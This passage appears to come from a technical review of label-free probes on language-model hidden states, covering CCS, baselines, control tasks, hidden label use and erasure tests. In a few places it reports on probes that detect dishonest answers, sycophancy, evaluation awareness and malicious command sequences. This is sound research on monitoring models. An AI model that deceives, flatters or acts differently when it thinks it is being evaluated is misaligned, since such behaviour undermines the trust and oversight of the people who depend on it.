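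| Consensus ensemble | Combines many random directions or principal components, reversing those that mostly disagree with the rest |
| Easy-weighted ensemble | Gives more weight to directions that do well on the easy task |

The ensembles used 128 or 256 directions. For comparison, the team tested random probes, prompts with randomly labelled examples, and supervised versions of prompting and probing. They used test labels to choose the sign of each fully unsupervised probe, and they chose the layer by how well CCS did on an unmodified maths dataset, so the unsupervised results are somewhat inflated.

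**Salient features.** In the first test, each maths problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the method had to pick the correct one. The researchers then added a remark that a professor favoured one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy with this remark, compared with less than 5 when one of the solutions had extra punctuation and less than 2 after a change of tense. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve CCS or the principal component when the professor's opinion was present, so its success with random words does not carry over reliably.

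The next test used political statements whose accuracy was unrelated to their political leaning. When the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's scores tracked political leaning, as they should. When the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct, the scores still tracked political leaning for every method except the ensembles of principal components. On comments from news sites, when the prompt was about sexual explicitness, the scores from every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, so no method avoided the problem in both tests.

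A detector of rare failures has to be trained on data that contains few of them. One test used sequences of ten computer commands, and some sequences downloaded and ran a dummy malicious program. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method reached an AUROC above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which was trained on labels about the sizes of numbers instead of these sequences. It transferred surprisingly well with the 70-billion-parameter model, scoring 0.87, but scored only 0.67 with the smaller model, for which CCS reached 0.75 with a balanced training set. The dataset also has a possible shortcut, because 58% of the safe sequences include a command written by a weaker model and none of the malicious ones do.

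On the maths problems, CCS did worse when every training solution was correct, but not when every one was wrong. The effect of an unbalanced training set therefore depends on the task and on which answer is missing.

**Unanswerable items.** The last dataset mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good probe would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the opinions. The researchers measured this with

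relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

where G stands for the scores of the maths solutions and X for an equal mixture of both kinds of score. If the maths scores have a variance of 4, the opinion scores a variance of 1, and both have the same average, relative confidence is 2/2.5, or 80%. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, it is 50%.

Some methods ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. Their confidence was similar for opinions and arithmetic. CCS partly separated the items by source dataset, a salient difference that the researchers had created by mixing two dissimilar sources. A real collection of hard questions might not contain such an obvious difference.

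Ensembles and easy labels therefore helped in some cases, but not consistently. An ensemble can recover a concept that the leading component misses, but its directions can also converge on political leaning or a professor's opinion. Easy labels point the probe towards truth on the easy task, but that direction may not carry over to the hard one. Nobody would have the labels to detect either failure on a task that people cannot judge.

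## Comparing label-free probes with supervised ones

On a task that people can label, a researcher can train a supervised probe with the labels and a label-free probe without them, then compare the results. The comparison is fair if both probes have the same form, read the same hidden states, and use the same training and test items. Each group of related items should also be kept together in either the training set or the test set. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed individual tokens of written reasoning and split their data by question because hidden states from the same piece of reasoning are strongly correlated.

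Published comparisons do not always meet these conditions. The supervised probe of Burns and colleagues receives both hidden states of a contrast pair and has separate weights for each. CCS has to use the same weights for both, so the supervised probe has about twice as many. Some of its 12.5-point lead over CCS may come from these extra weights rather than from the labels.

Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) corrected a similar mismatch in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*. They used four frozen models to detect environmental, social and governance (ESG) content in sentences from company reports and news. At first, they trained their linear probe on 1,600 sentences at a time and a competing supervised method on 1,000. They repeated the test with the same 1,000 training sentences for both, and the linear probe still scored higher in all 12 combinations of model and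 topic, by 4.3 points on average.

### What each comparator isolates

A score of 0.78 means little without something to compare it with. Five comparators are common:

| Comparator | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Random direction | Whether training found anything that an arbitrary direction would miss |
| First principal component | Whether the loss adds anything to the most prominent difference in the data |
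| Zero-shot prompt | Whether the hidden states give more than the model's own answer |
| Text-only classifier | Whether the hidden states give more than the words |
| Supervised ceiling | How much readable information the label-free probe missed |

**Random directions.** *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested how well random directions separate evaluation prompts from ordinary user prompts. In all six models, AUROC stayed near 0.5 at every layer. When the sign is random, the expected AUROC is always 0.5, because w and −w are equally likely and their AUROCs add up to 1. The small spread around 0.5 is more informative, because directions scoring 0.3 and 0.7 would also average 0.5, but choosing each sign with labels would raise that average to 0.7. A random baseline should therefore get its sign in the same way as the probe it is compared with.

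Zero-shot prompting is a natural comparison for label-free probes because it also needs no labels. Hazenoot and colleagues' supervised probes beat the models' yes-or-no answers in all 12 combinations, by an average of 6.1 points of accuracy and 0.046 of AUROC. Part of the accuracy gap comes from the threshold. On environmental sentences, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B was 7.4 points more accurate than the model's answers, but its AUROC was only 0.014 higher. The answers ranked the sentences almost as well as the probe did, but the threshold between "yes" and "no" was in the wrong place. Reporting both measures, or calibrating the prompt as Burns and colleagues did, prevents a threshold problem from being mistaken for knowledge that the prompt fails to elicit.

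The usual text-only classifier is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, and it has the same form as a linear probe with a sigmoid. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) explains that TF-IDF features count how often each word occurs in a text and give less weight to words that occur in most texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest baseline without access to hidden states.

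A probe's advantage can look much smaller when it is compared with a text baseline instead of chance. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), the best probe for ten emotions was 63.6% accurate, compared with 10% for chance and 54.6% for TF-IDF, so the hidden states added 9 points over the words alone. A probe on the token vectors before the first layer reached 54.5%, so the extra points came from the model's processing. For sycophancy, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a gap of only 0.01 to 0.03 in AUROC on a Gemma model. The gap was larger for sentiment in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), where a probe transferred without new labels scored 0.97 and TF-IDF scored 0.83. Word counts handle phrases such as "not bad" poorly.

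A weak text baseline makes any probe look good. On governance sentences, Hazenoot and colleagues' best probe had an F1 of 0.733, far above the 0.128 for a short list of governance words but only slightly above the 0.695 for TF-IDF.

TF-IDF classifiers learn from labels, so a label-free probe that scores lower than one has not necessarily failed. The classifier also improves with more labels, and in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* its AUROC for toxicity rose from 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with about 5,000. A closer comparison for a label-free probe is a classifier that uses only words but learns from the same structure as the probe, such as the order of passages.

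If a label-free probe does badly, either the hidden states lack the concept in linear form or the probe missed it. A supervised probe helps to tell which. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared supervised probes with a simpler direction, the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of texts. It calls this direction unsupervised, although knowing which group each text belongs to amounts to having labels. One of the supervised methods led by only 0.002 in AUROC on 54 easy cases but by 0.117 on 22 hard ones, a contrast that an average over all cases would have hidden. On some concepts the supervised probes did as well as usual while the simpler direction did worse, so the hidden states contained the information and the simpler method missed it.

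### The share of the gap recovered

To compare results across tasks, one can express the label-free score as a share of the distance between chance and the ceiling:

share recovered = (label-free − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

With a label-free score of 0.78, chance at 0.50 and a ceiling of 0.90, the share is 0.28/0.40 = 0.70. The accuracies that Burns and colleagues report, with chance at 50%, give these shares:

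| Model | CCS | Supervised probe | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1% | 79.8% | 0.41 |
| GPT-J | 61.7% | 78.1% | 0.42 |
| T5 | 71.5% | 84.6% | 0.62 |
| DeBERTa | 78.5% | 86.1% | 0.79 |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1% | 89.8% | 0.81 |
| Average scores | 71.2% | 83.7% | 0.63 |

Calibrated prompting, at 67.2%, recovers 0.51 of the gap on average. CCS does better than prompting but leaves more than a third of the gap unrecovered, and more than half with RoBERTa and GPT-J.

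The result depends on what counts as chance. If random probes, each with its sign chosen to give the higher score, average 0.65 on a task where a supervised probe scores 0.90, a score of 0.78 recovers only 0.13/0.25 = 0.52 of the gap. This matters for CCS because *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports about 75% from such random probes on some easy datasets. Chance also rises when researchers reverse a predicted ranking to improve its score, as Stoehr and colleagues did.

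The share is unstable when the ceiling is low. With a ceiling of 0.55, a probe at 0.53 recovers 0.60 of the gap and one at 0.54 recovers 0.80. Random variation in the test items could easily produce that difference, so it is best to report the three scores as well. The share can also exceed 1, because the "ceiling" is only the score of one supervised probe, which may have overfitted or transfer badly to new data.

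### Equal scores, different directions

Even a share of 1 does not show that the two probes found the same thing. Suppose the hidden states of medical notes contain two numbers, one for whether the symptoms sound serious and one for whether the note is long. Each is 1 or −1, and each matches the doctor's verdict of "severe" or "mild" in 80% of notes. A supervised probe that uses only the symptom number and a label-free probe that uses only the length number are both 80% accurate, although their directions are at right angles.

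Agreement on individual notes can reveal the difference. Two probes that are each 80% accurate on a yes-or-no question can agree on anywhere from 60% of the notes, if they are never wrong about the same one, to 100%, if they are wrong about the same ones. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Agreement close to 68% would suggest that the probes have little in common beyond their correlation with the verdict. For graded scores, one can check whether the two probes put notes with the same human rating in a similar order.

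New data provide a stronger test. In a hospital where every note has the same length, the length probe would fall to 50%, while the symptom probe could stay at 80%. *Circe* (2026) tested how well supervised detectors of correct answers transfer. One detector was a set of linear probes trained on labelled answers to questions about common misconceptions. On Llama3-8B-Instruct's own answers to four benchmarks, the detectors' AUROCs were between 0.46 and 0.58. The linear probes failed even on the questions from their own training data. Three label-free methods based on the model's internal states exceeded 0.55 on every benchmark.

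A label-free method can fail if its target is wrong. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on correctness labels separated correct answers from incorrect ones, but probes trained on semantic entropy did not. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that a range of unsupervised uncertainty measures, including semantic entropy, did little better than chance on long answers. Label-free methods therefore do not always transfer better than supervised ones.

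The angle between two probes is less informative than how closely their outputs agree. Suppose one number in the hidden state is severity plus noise, and another is the same noise alone. The best linear probe subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). The difference between the average states of severe and mild notes points along (1, 0). The cosine between these two directions is only 0.71, although both come from the same concept. For this reason, Mehrafarin and Konstas built their directions from group averages rather than from a probe's weights.

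A cosine close to 1 does not necessarily mean that a probe has found the only direction that works. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* ran CCS from ten random starting points and got roughly the same direction each time, but many directions at right angles to that one worked nearly as well.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this with a control task. The main task was to predict whether each word in a sentence is a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, each word in the vocabulary was given a random type that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its type.

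Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of the language model ELMo, the results were:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained 0.1 points on the real task but 21.6 on the random one, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first, at 96.6%, but had a higher selectivity of 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which helps with memorising.

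In a control task, each word, such as "dog", has the same random label in training and testing, so a probe can do well by memorising. Shuffling the labels should instead reduce test accuracy to chance, as it did in *From Encoding to Generation*, where accuracy was 10.6% for ten emotions.

Barez and colleagues read high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states really encode the property, which may be too strong. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are little like language. In a real sentence "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on the control task, which made it look like the least selective method tested, although the paper's other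 experiments suggested otherwise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the hidden states, which accounts for the effort needed to learn the labels as well as the final accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang's design needs words that recur, and whole texts rarely do. Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted it to positions in a sequence and measured selectivity as a difference in AUROC. A label-free probe has no labels to randomise, but one can randomise its structure. For CCS, one could pair the "Yes" text of one question with the "No" text of another. If the loss on these new pairs were just as low, the probe would not be using the opposition between answers. A clear difference would show that it does, but not that it has found truth.

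### Where labels slip back in

A probe whose loss uses no labels can still depend on them through the researcher's choices. The best-known example is the probe's sign, which both Burns and colleagues and Canavan and colleagues chose with test labels. This adds little accuracy to a probe that guesses at random, since the better of its two signs would average about 52% on 400 balanced test questions. The random probes that reached about 75% gained much more because their directions were related to the answers, and the labels were used to pick the better sign.

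Choosing the layer can also inflate a score. If the true accuracy is 70% at each of 32 layers, the test set has 100 items, and errors are unrelated across layers, the best layer would score almost 80% by luck. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real effect is smaller. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* reports the highest test correlation across layers, which makes its figures somewhat optimistic. *Why2Speak* (2026) uses nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer using further splits of the training data, without the test items. *Represented but misread* (2026) fixes the layer at two thirds of the model's depth when it compares models. Fixing the depth requires no labels, nor does choosing the layer with the lowest unlabelled loss, although a low loss doesn't guarantee the right concept.

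The prompt may affect a probe's results more than the layer does. In *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, spelling out the rating scale in the prompt helped most with grades of diabetic eye disease, where the correlation more than doubled. For the age of historical photographs, it rose from 0.551–0.586 to 0.773–0.843. If the researcher tunes the prompt for the supervised probe and gives the label-free one a neutral prompt, the comparison mostly measures the difference in prompts. A label-free probe can use a written description of the scale, but choosing the description that scores best on labelled data uses labels. Burns and colleagues avoided this by averaging over 8 to 13 prompts per dataset.

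The choice of when to stop training is easier to overlook. A temporal probe's agreement with human severity ratings might rise from 0.60 to 0.80, then drop to 0.65 as the probe starts to track elapsed time, while its unlabelled loss falls throughout. Only someone with ratings would know to stop at 0.80. Training for a fixed number of steps, or using a stopping rule based on the loss for held-out unlabelled data, avoids relying on ratings.

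Thresholds have the same weakness. When Hazenoot and colleagues chose the rival method's threshold on the test set instead of on separate validation data, its accuracy rose by only 1.3 points on average, but in the worst case F1 rose from 0.407 to 0.659.

Two signs, 32 layers, nine prompts and ten stopping points give 5,760 versions of a probe. The best of them may look impressive even if a typical one is useless. One fair approach is to count the labels used to choose a version, then compare the chosen probe with a supervised probe that had the same number of labels for training and tuning.

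### Checking degree as well as separation

A probe for a graded concept should order examples by degree as well as separate high from low. Suppose a probe ranks six notes with severities from 1 to 6 as 3, 2, 1, 6, 5, 4. Its AUROC for separating the three severe notes from the three mild ones is 1, but Spearman's ρ is only 0.54 because the order within each half is backwards. The probe should therefore also be compared with human ratings by rank correlation, both overall and within narrow bands of the scale.

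Disagreement among raters limits the correlation a probe can reach. If each rating is the true severity plus an independent error of similar size across raters, and two raters correlate at r, a perfect probe would correlate with either rater at about √r. With r = 0.64, the limit is 0.80. Comparing the probe with the average of three raters raises the limit to about 0.92. A probe can therefore agree with a rater more closely than another rater does without being better than people in any interesting sense. The calculation fails if the raters share a bias, since a probe with the same bias can exceed the limit.

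Hazenoot and colleagues' data show how annotator disagreement affects yes-or-no labels. All three annotators agreed on 92.3% of the social sentences but only 87.0% of the governance ones, and governance was also the hardest topic for the probes. Some of the rival method's most confident errors were on sentences with debatable labels. For example, it gave a high environmental score to a company's description of itself as environmentally conscious, which the annotators had marked as not environmental.

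Because their dataset contained no ratings of degree, the researchers built texts with a known amount of each concept. In this mixture test, each paragraph had 10 sentences, k of which were about the topic, with k from 0 to 10. They made 30 paragraphs for each k and measured the Spearman correlation between k and the probe's score. For probes that average the hidden states of all tokens, the correlation was between 0.82 and 0.93. When they left out the paragraphs with k = 0 and k = 10, which are the easiest to place, it was between 0.76 and 0.91.

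These results follow partly from averaging. A linear probe's score on an averaged hidden state is the average of its token scores, so replacing an ordinary sentence with one about the topic usually raises the score. Probes that read only the last token lack this advantage, and their correlations on the environmental paragraphs were 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.90 to 0.93 for probes that read the average.

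The mixture test suits label-free probes because it needs only yes-or-no labels for single sentences, and only for testing. But it measures how much of a text is about a topic rather than intensity. For example, a medical note with one sentence about a heart attack describes a sicker patient than a note with ten sentences about a cold. Hazenoot and colleagues leave validation against human ratings of degree to future work.

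### Would a few labels do?

If people can label the concept, a small labelled set may work better than a clever label-free loss. With 100 labelled sentences, Hazenoot and colleagues' probes averaged about 86% accuracy over the 12 combinations, compared with 90% with 1,000. They matched or beat the model's own answer in eight combinations with 100 labels and in 11 with 250. The true number of labels is higher because the researchers also used labelled sentences to choose the prompts and the pooling rule.

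Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positive examples to detect spam emails with Gemma-2-9b and dishonest answers with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Adding many negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) raised AUROC by 0.045 and 0.055 respectively, compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain almost disappeared. They used fixed settings instead of a validation set, which avoids one source of hidden labels. The gains are averages over the five best types of probe, so they may be slightly optimistic.

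The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini to write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as collecting twice as many real ones, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse. When they tested the probes on text messages instead of emails, extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 0.031, so their benefit was unclear. The researchers caution that spam is a simple concept for a modern model.

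The result is most useful for rare yes-or-no concepts, where almost any unlabelled item can serve as a negative example. This doesn't work for severity, since most patients are ill to some degree. A few ratings can still determine the sign of a label-free probe. If the probe orders 80% of pairs correctly, a majority vote over five independent labelled pairs picks the right sign about 94% of the time. Choosing among directions takes more labels. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* estimates that picking out one combination of the 20 orthogonal directions CCS found would take at least 20 bits, and a yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit.

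The case for label-free probes is stronger when people cannot label the concept reliably. Suppose experts check mathematical proofs, miss a subtle error in 20% of them and judge the rest correctly. A supervised probe that learns their judgements perfectly scores 100% on their labels but is right about only 80% of the proofs, and more labels of the same kind would not help. A label-free probe that detected every error would score 80% on the experts' labels. With chance at 50%, it would appear to recover only 0.60 of the gap between chance and the supervised probe, although it is the better probe.

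One compromise is to train a probe on labels from easier cases. Mallen and colleagues found that both supervised and unsupervised probes on middle layers generalised well from easy examples to hard ones, but easy labels helped less consistently in tests by Canavan and colleagues. A supervised probe is therefore the better default where people can reliably label a hundred examples. Where they can't, training one probe on easy labels and another on structure in unlabelled data at least lets experts examine the cases where the two disagree, though this would miss errors that both probes share.

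## What a successful probe shows about the model

Suppose a probe ranks new patients' notes by severity about as well as a doctor does. This could support three different claims about the language model:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is decodable | A probe can recover it from the hidden states | A good score on new texts, compared with suitable baselines |
| The model represents it as such | The hidden states vary with the concept itself, beyond anything that merely accompanies it | A signal that remains after controlling for those companions |
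| The model uses it | The outputs depend on this information | Outputs that change as expected when someone alters the information |

A probe can decode a concept even if the model does not represent it as such. Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (*When and How Long?*, 2026) trained a linear probe to read the day of the year from the hidden states of Pythia 1.4B, a small open model. The probe explained 95.6% of the variance even when the model was untrained. An untrained network has had no opportunity to learn anything about the calendar, but its random weights still turn different tokens into different vectors, and a probe with labels can learn which vectors go with March.

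A model can also represent a concept without using it. If someone asks how many words a medical note contains, the hidden states may encode how sick the patient is, but changing that information should not change the count. Whether a model uses a concept therefore depends on the task.

### Separating a concept from its companions

When a probe is meant to detect how good a model's outputs are, the property most likely to vary with quality is the model's confidence. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained linear probes to predict the loss at each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The text supplies the next token, so the target needs no human labels. But the loss is usually lower when the model gives its top token a probability of 0.95 than when it gives it 0.2, and anyone can read that probability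 from the model's output without a probe.

Carmichael controlled for confidence with a partial correlation. This method ranks all tokens by probe score, loss, the model's highest probability and the length of the hidden state vector. It then uses a linear formula to predict each of the first two rankings from the other two, subtracts the predictions, and correlates what is left. For the smallest GPT-2, the correlation between probe score and loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, the controls reduced the correlation by 60.3% on average, with a range of 43.8% to 75.8%.

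For GPT-2, a signal of 0.140 remained even after Carmichael also controlled for the predictions of a small network trained on the final layer. The probe therefore read information from the middle layers that this network could not recover from the final one. Carmichael notes that this measures what a linear probe can read and does not show that the model uses it. A label-free probe for answer quality needs the same controls, because its score may mostly repeat the model's confidence.

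A probe for a linguistic concept can also succeed by detecting a correlated feature. "Dog" is nearly always a noun, so a probe can predict its grammatical category just by recognising the word. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this with an encoding probe, a linear regression that instead predicts hidden states from known features, such as the word and its grammatical role. They then refit the regression without one of the features and measure how much worse it predicts the hidden states.

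Suppose the full set of features leaves 40% of the variance in the hidden states unexplained. Removing the words raises this to 55%, but removing the grammatical categories raises it only to 41%. The categories then explain just one percentage point of the variance that the words don't, even if an ordinary probe predicts the categories with 85% accuracy.

In BERT and the speech model wav2vec2, removing the grammatical features increased the unexplained variance even with word vectors still included. The hidden states therefore seem to contain grammatical information beyond vocabulary, although the word vectors contributed more. Each word was represented imperfectly, by a single fixed vector, so some of the apparently grammatical information could still be about vocabulary.

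A probe's accuracy on a feature is a poor guide to how much that feature shapes the hidden states. Ordinary probes on wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but speech sounds contributed more to the hidden states. Shen and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to recognise speakers. A probe could still identify speech sounds from the copy's top layers with above-baseline accuracy, but removing speech sounds from the encoding probe made almost no difference there.

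To apply this test to severity, a researcher would predict hidden states from human severity ratings together with each note's length, position, date and vocabulary. If leaving out the ratings did not make the predictions worse, the probe would probably be picking up other features that vary with severity. The comparison between features is rough, because a feature described by many numbers can appear to contribute more than one described by few. The researcher also only observes the model, so the test cannot show whether the model uses what it represents.

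### Erasing, steering and swapping

To test for use, researchers change the hidden states while the model is running and see what happens to its output. Suppose the probe's direction is u = (1, 0), the current hidden state is h = (3, 4), and another input has the hidden state h′ = (−1, 2):

| Intervention | Formula | New hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing | h − (h·u)u | (0, 4) |
| Steering, with α = 2 | h + αu | (5, 4) |
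| Swapping | h − (h·u)u + (h′·u)u | (−1, 4) |

Erasing a direction tests whether the model's output depends on it. If the output stays the same, the model may not use the concept, or it may also store the information elsewhere. If the output gets worse, the cause could be the loss of other information encoded along the same direction. It could also be an abnormal hidden state. If the value along the direction is normally between 8 and 12, setting it to zero creates a state unlike any the model normally produces. Researchers therefore compare the damage with that from erasing random directions, and check whether performance on unrelated tasks also drops.

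Steering tests whether a direction can influence the output, as it did for the value axis. It does not show that the direction normally does so, because strong steering can put the model in abnormal states.

Swapping avoids extreme values because the new value comes from a real input. It also allows a more specific prediction. If a note about a cold receives the severity component of a note about a heart attack, the model's advice should become more urgent but still be about a cold. If the model instead gave advice about chest pain, that would suggest the direction encodes more than severity.

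There is good evidence that models use some graded quantities. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues studied how models answer questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They found a small set of directions that encode numerical attributes such as birth year, and changing the hidden states along these directions changed the models' answers. Their method was supervised, since it needed the true values to find the directions.

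Another approach is to block information on its way to the output. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) does this for dates in prompts, such as the year in "In 1995, the president of France was". Blocking the date from reaching the subject's tokens ("France") worsens the prediction when done in earlier layers, and blocking it from reaching the final token does so in later layers. Blocking it from reaching the words for the relation ("the president of") has little effect. The model therefore uses the date, both through the subject's tokens and directly at the final token.

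### A date probe that the model can do without

Fadnavis and colleagues applied the erasure test to questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?", to which the answer is 99. Their main model, Gemma 2 2B, answered 42% of these questions correctly.

The probe treats the year as a circle, so that 31 December is next to 1 January. It predicts the sine and cosine of each date's angle. For example, 15 March is day 74 of 365, which gives an angle of 73° and targets of about 0.96 and 0.29. At layer 1, the probe explained 98% of the variance. By the usual standard for probes, Gemma represents the date almost perfectly.

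At the same layer, the researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for directions that matter to the answers. In their version, DAS trains a set of four directions so that erasing them does as much damage as possible. They then compared several erasures:

| What they erased at layer 1 | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The date probe's directions | 0.6 |
| Four random directions, on average | 0.04 |
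| Directions chosen by LEACE | −1.0 (a slight gain) |
| The first four principal components | 18.5 |
| The four DAS directions | 42.0 |

Erasing the probe's directions had no more effect than some of the random erasures, whereas erasing the DAS directions reduced accuracy to zero. The results were similar in three other models with up to 9 billion parameters, where erasing the DAS directions reduced accuracy from 44–51% to 0–6%. For single-digit addition in Gemma, the probe was perfect, yet erasing its directions did not reduce accuracy. Erasing the DAS directions reduced it by 68 points.

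The researchers also measured the angle between the probe's directions and the DAS directions. For two random sets of k directions in a space with d dimensions, the expected angle is about

arccos √(k/d)

In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, a random direction would typically be about 88.3° from the subspace spanned by the DAS directions (k = 2). The probe's measured angle was 88°, so it was about as far from the DAS directions as a random direction would be.

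This angle is weaker evidence than it may appear, because almost any two small sets of directions are nearly perpendicular in so many dimensions. The first four principal components were also about 87° from the DAS directions, yet erasing them caused a drop of 18.5 points. The erasure results are therefore the more important part of the study.

Gemma must use the dates in some form, because it could not work out the number of days without them, but the study shows that its answers do not depend on the particular directions from which the probe reads the date. Fadnavis and colleagues suggest that the probe reads *when* something happens, whereas the DAS directions are part of the later layers' computation of *how long* it lasts.

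It is less clear what the DAS directions contain. They were trained to cause damage when erased, and with them erased, none of Gemma's answers began with a number. At layer 1, the features most closely aligned with them respond to forms of "to be", which appear in the question. Erasing the directions may therefore have stopped Gemma from detecting what kind of answer the question called for. The damage was fairly specific. Accuracy stayed at 100% on 80 addition questions and 80 counting questions, and fell from 37.5% to 27.5% on 80 questions about what remains after removing some items.

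The date probe was supervised, but the test needs only the probe's direction, so it works just as well for label-free probes.

### What the absence of labels adds

Label-free probes may seem to offer better evidence about a model than supervised ones. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody gave the probe any values of the concept.
2. The probe nevertheless orders texts by the concept.
3. The order must come either from labels or from the model.
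4. Therefore, the model itself orders texts by the concept.

The third premise is false, because the data, the pairing and the objective also impose structure. Agrawal and colleagues trained a word-based classifier, with no language model, on the order of radiology notes. It learned that "increased" and "suspicious" tend to appear in later notes, so that structure must have come from the notes and their order. Pairing texts that differ only in "Yes" and "No" removes most other differences before the probe is trained. The objective determines the form of the result. CCS pushes scores towards 0 and 1, so finding two groups does not show that the model divides texts into two groups. Similarly, a ranking loss produces a ranking even of things that have no natural order.

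Repeating the label-free training on an untrained copy of the model is one way to test the argument. If the new probe is as good as the original, the structure came from the texts and the probe's training setup. If the original is clearly better, the model's own training added something. Repeating the probe's training on word counts, or with the pairs mixed up, tests the other sources in the same way.

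A concept that a label-free probe finds is likely to be prominent in the hidden states, because the probe tends to settle on large differences. A supervised probe can find a very faint direction because it has labels to guide it. Prominent directions may also be more likely to affect what the model does. The calendar-date study gives this some support, since erasing the first four principal components did much more damage than erasing the directions of the supervised date probe.

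I think this defence is right about prominence, but prominence depends on the dataset. If two texts differ only in the answer they assert, truth may be the largest difference between their hidden states, even if it is a minor feature of the hidden states for ordinary text. The researcher has then specified the concept through the choice of pairs instead of through labels.

A concept's prominence also doesn't establish that the model uses it. A principal component mixes many features, and erasing it removes all of them, so any effect can't be attributed to the concept alone. A concept can also be easy to read without being prominent. Carmichael's probe reads from low-variance directions, and in the temporal-preference study the two leading components missed a distinction that a supervised probe read almost perfectly.

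### Criteria for representation and belief

Philosophers often reserve the word "representation" for information that helps to explain what a system does, so they include use in the definition. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that a model's hidden states represent a property:

- **Information:** a probe can recover the property from the hidden states.
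- **Use:** the model's output gets worse if someone removes this information and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged.
- **Misrepresentation:** the hidden state can be wrong about an input, and correcting it should then improve the output.

The second criterion is demanding because the erasure has to make the information harder to read for every probe that could plausibly stand in for how the later layers read it, and should leave the results of probes for all other properties unchanged. Harding's example is the sentence "The man with the children [blank] at us", where the model has to choose between "waves" and "wave". If erasing grammatical number makes the model unsure, the model may have been using number. But if the erasure also disrupted the model's analysis of the sentence structure, the test would not show which of the two losses caused the uncertainty.

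Neither of the main erasures in the calendar-date study fully meets this standard. Erasing one probe's directions may leave the date readable to another probe, though the LEACE result makes this less of a concern for linear probes. Erasing the DAS directions may have removed information about the question's form as well as about time.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, which makes them less useful for general explanations. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to reliable success at a task. For example, a severity score that is wrong about every mild illness could still work well for deciding whom to send to hospital.

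*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for when an internal representation of truth is enough like a belief to count as one: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

CCS relies on coherence, but Herrmann and Levinstein argue that coherence is too weak a criterion to identify beliefs, because "most Westerners believe this" can be just as coherent as "this is true". Accuracy is not enough either. In earlier work, they found that the accuracy of supervised truth probes fell from more than 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences.

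Both sets of criteria can be adapted to a graded concept such as severity:

| Criterion | What a severity probe should show |
|---|---|
| Information, accuracy | It orders notes as doctors do, at least where doctors agree |
| Coherence | Rewording a note leaves its score unchanged, and adding "no chest pain" does not raise it |
| Uniformity | The same direction works for burns, infections and heart disease, with the same end meaning "more severe" |
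| Use | Raising the severity component makes the model's advice more urgent |
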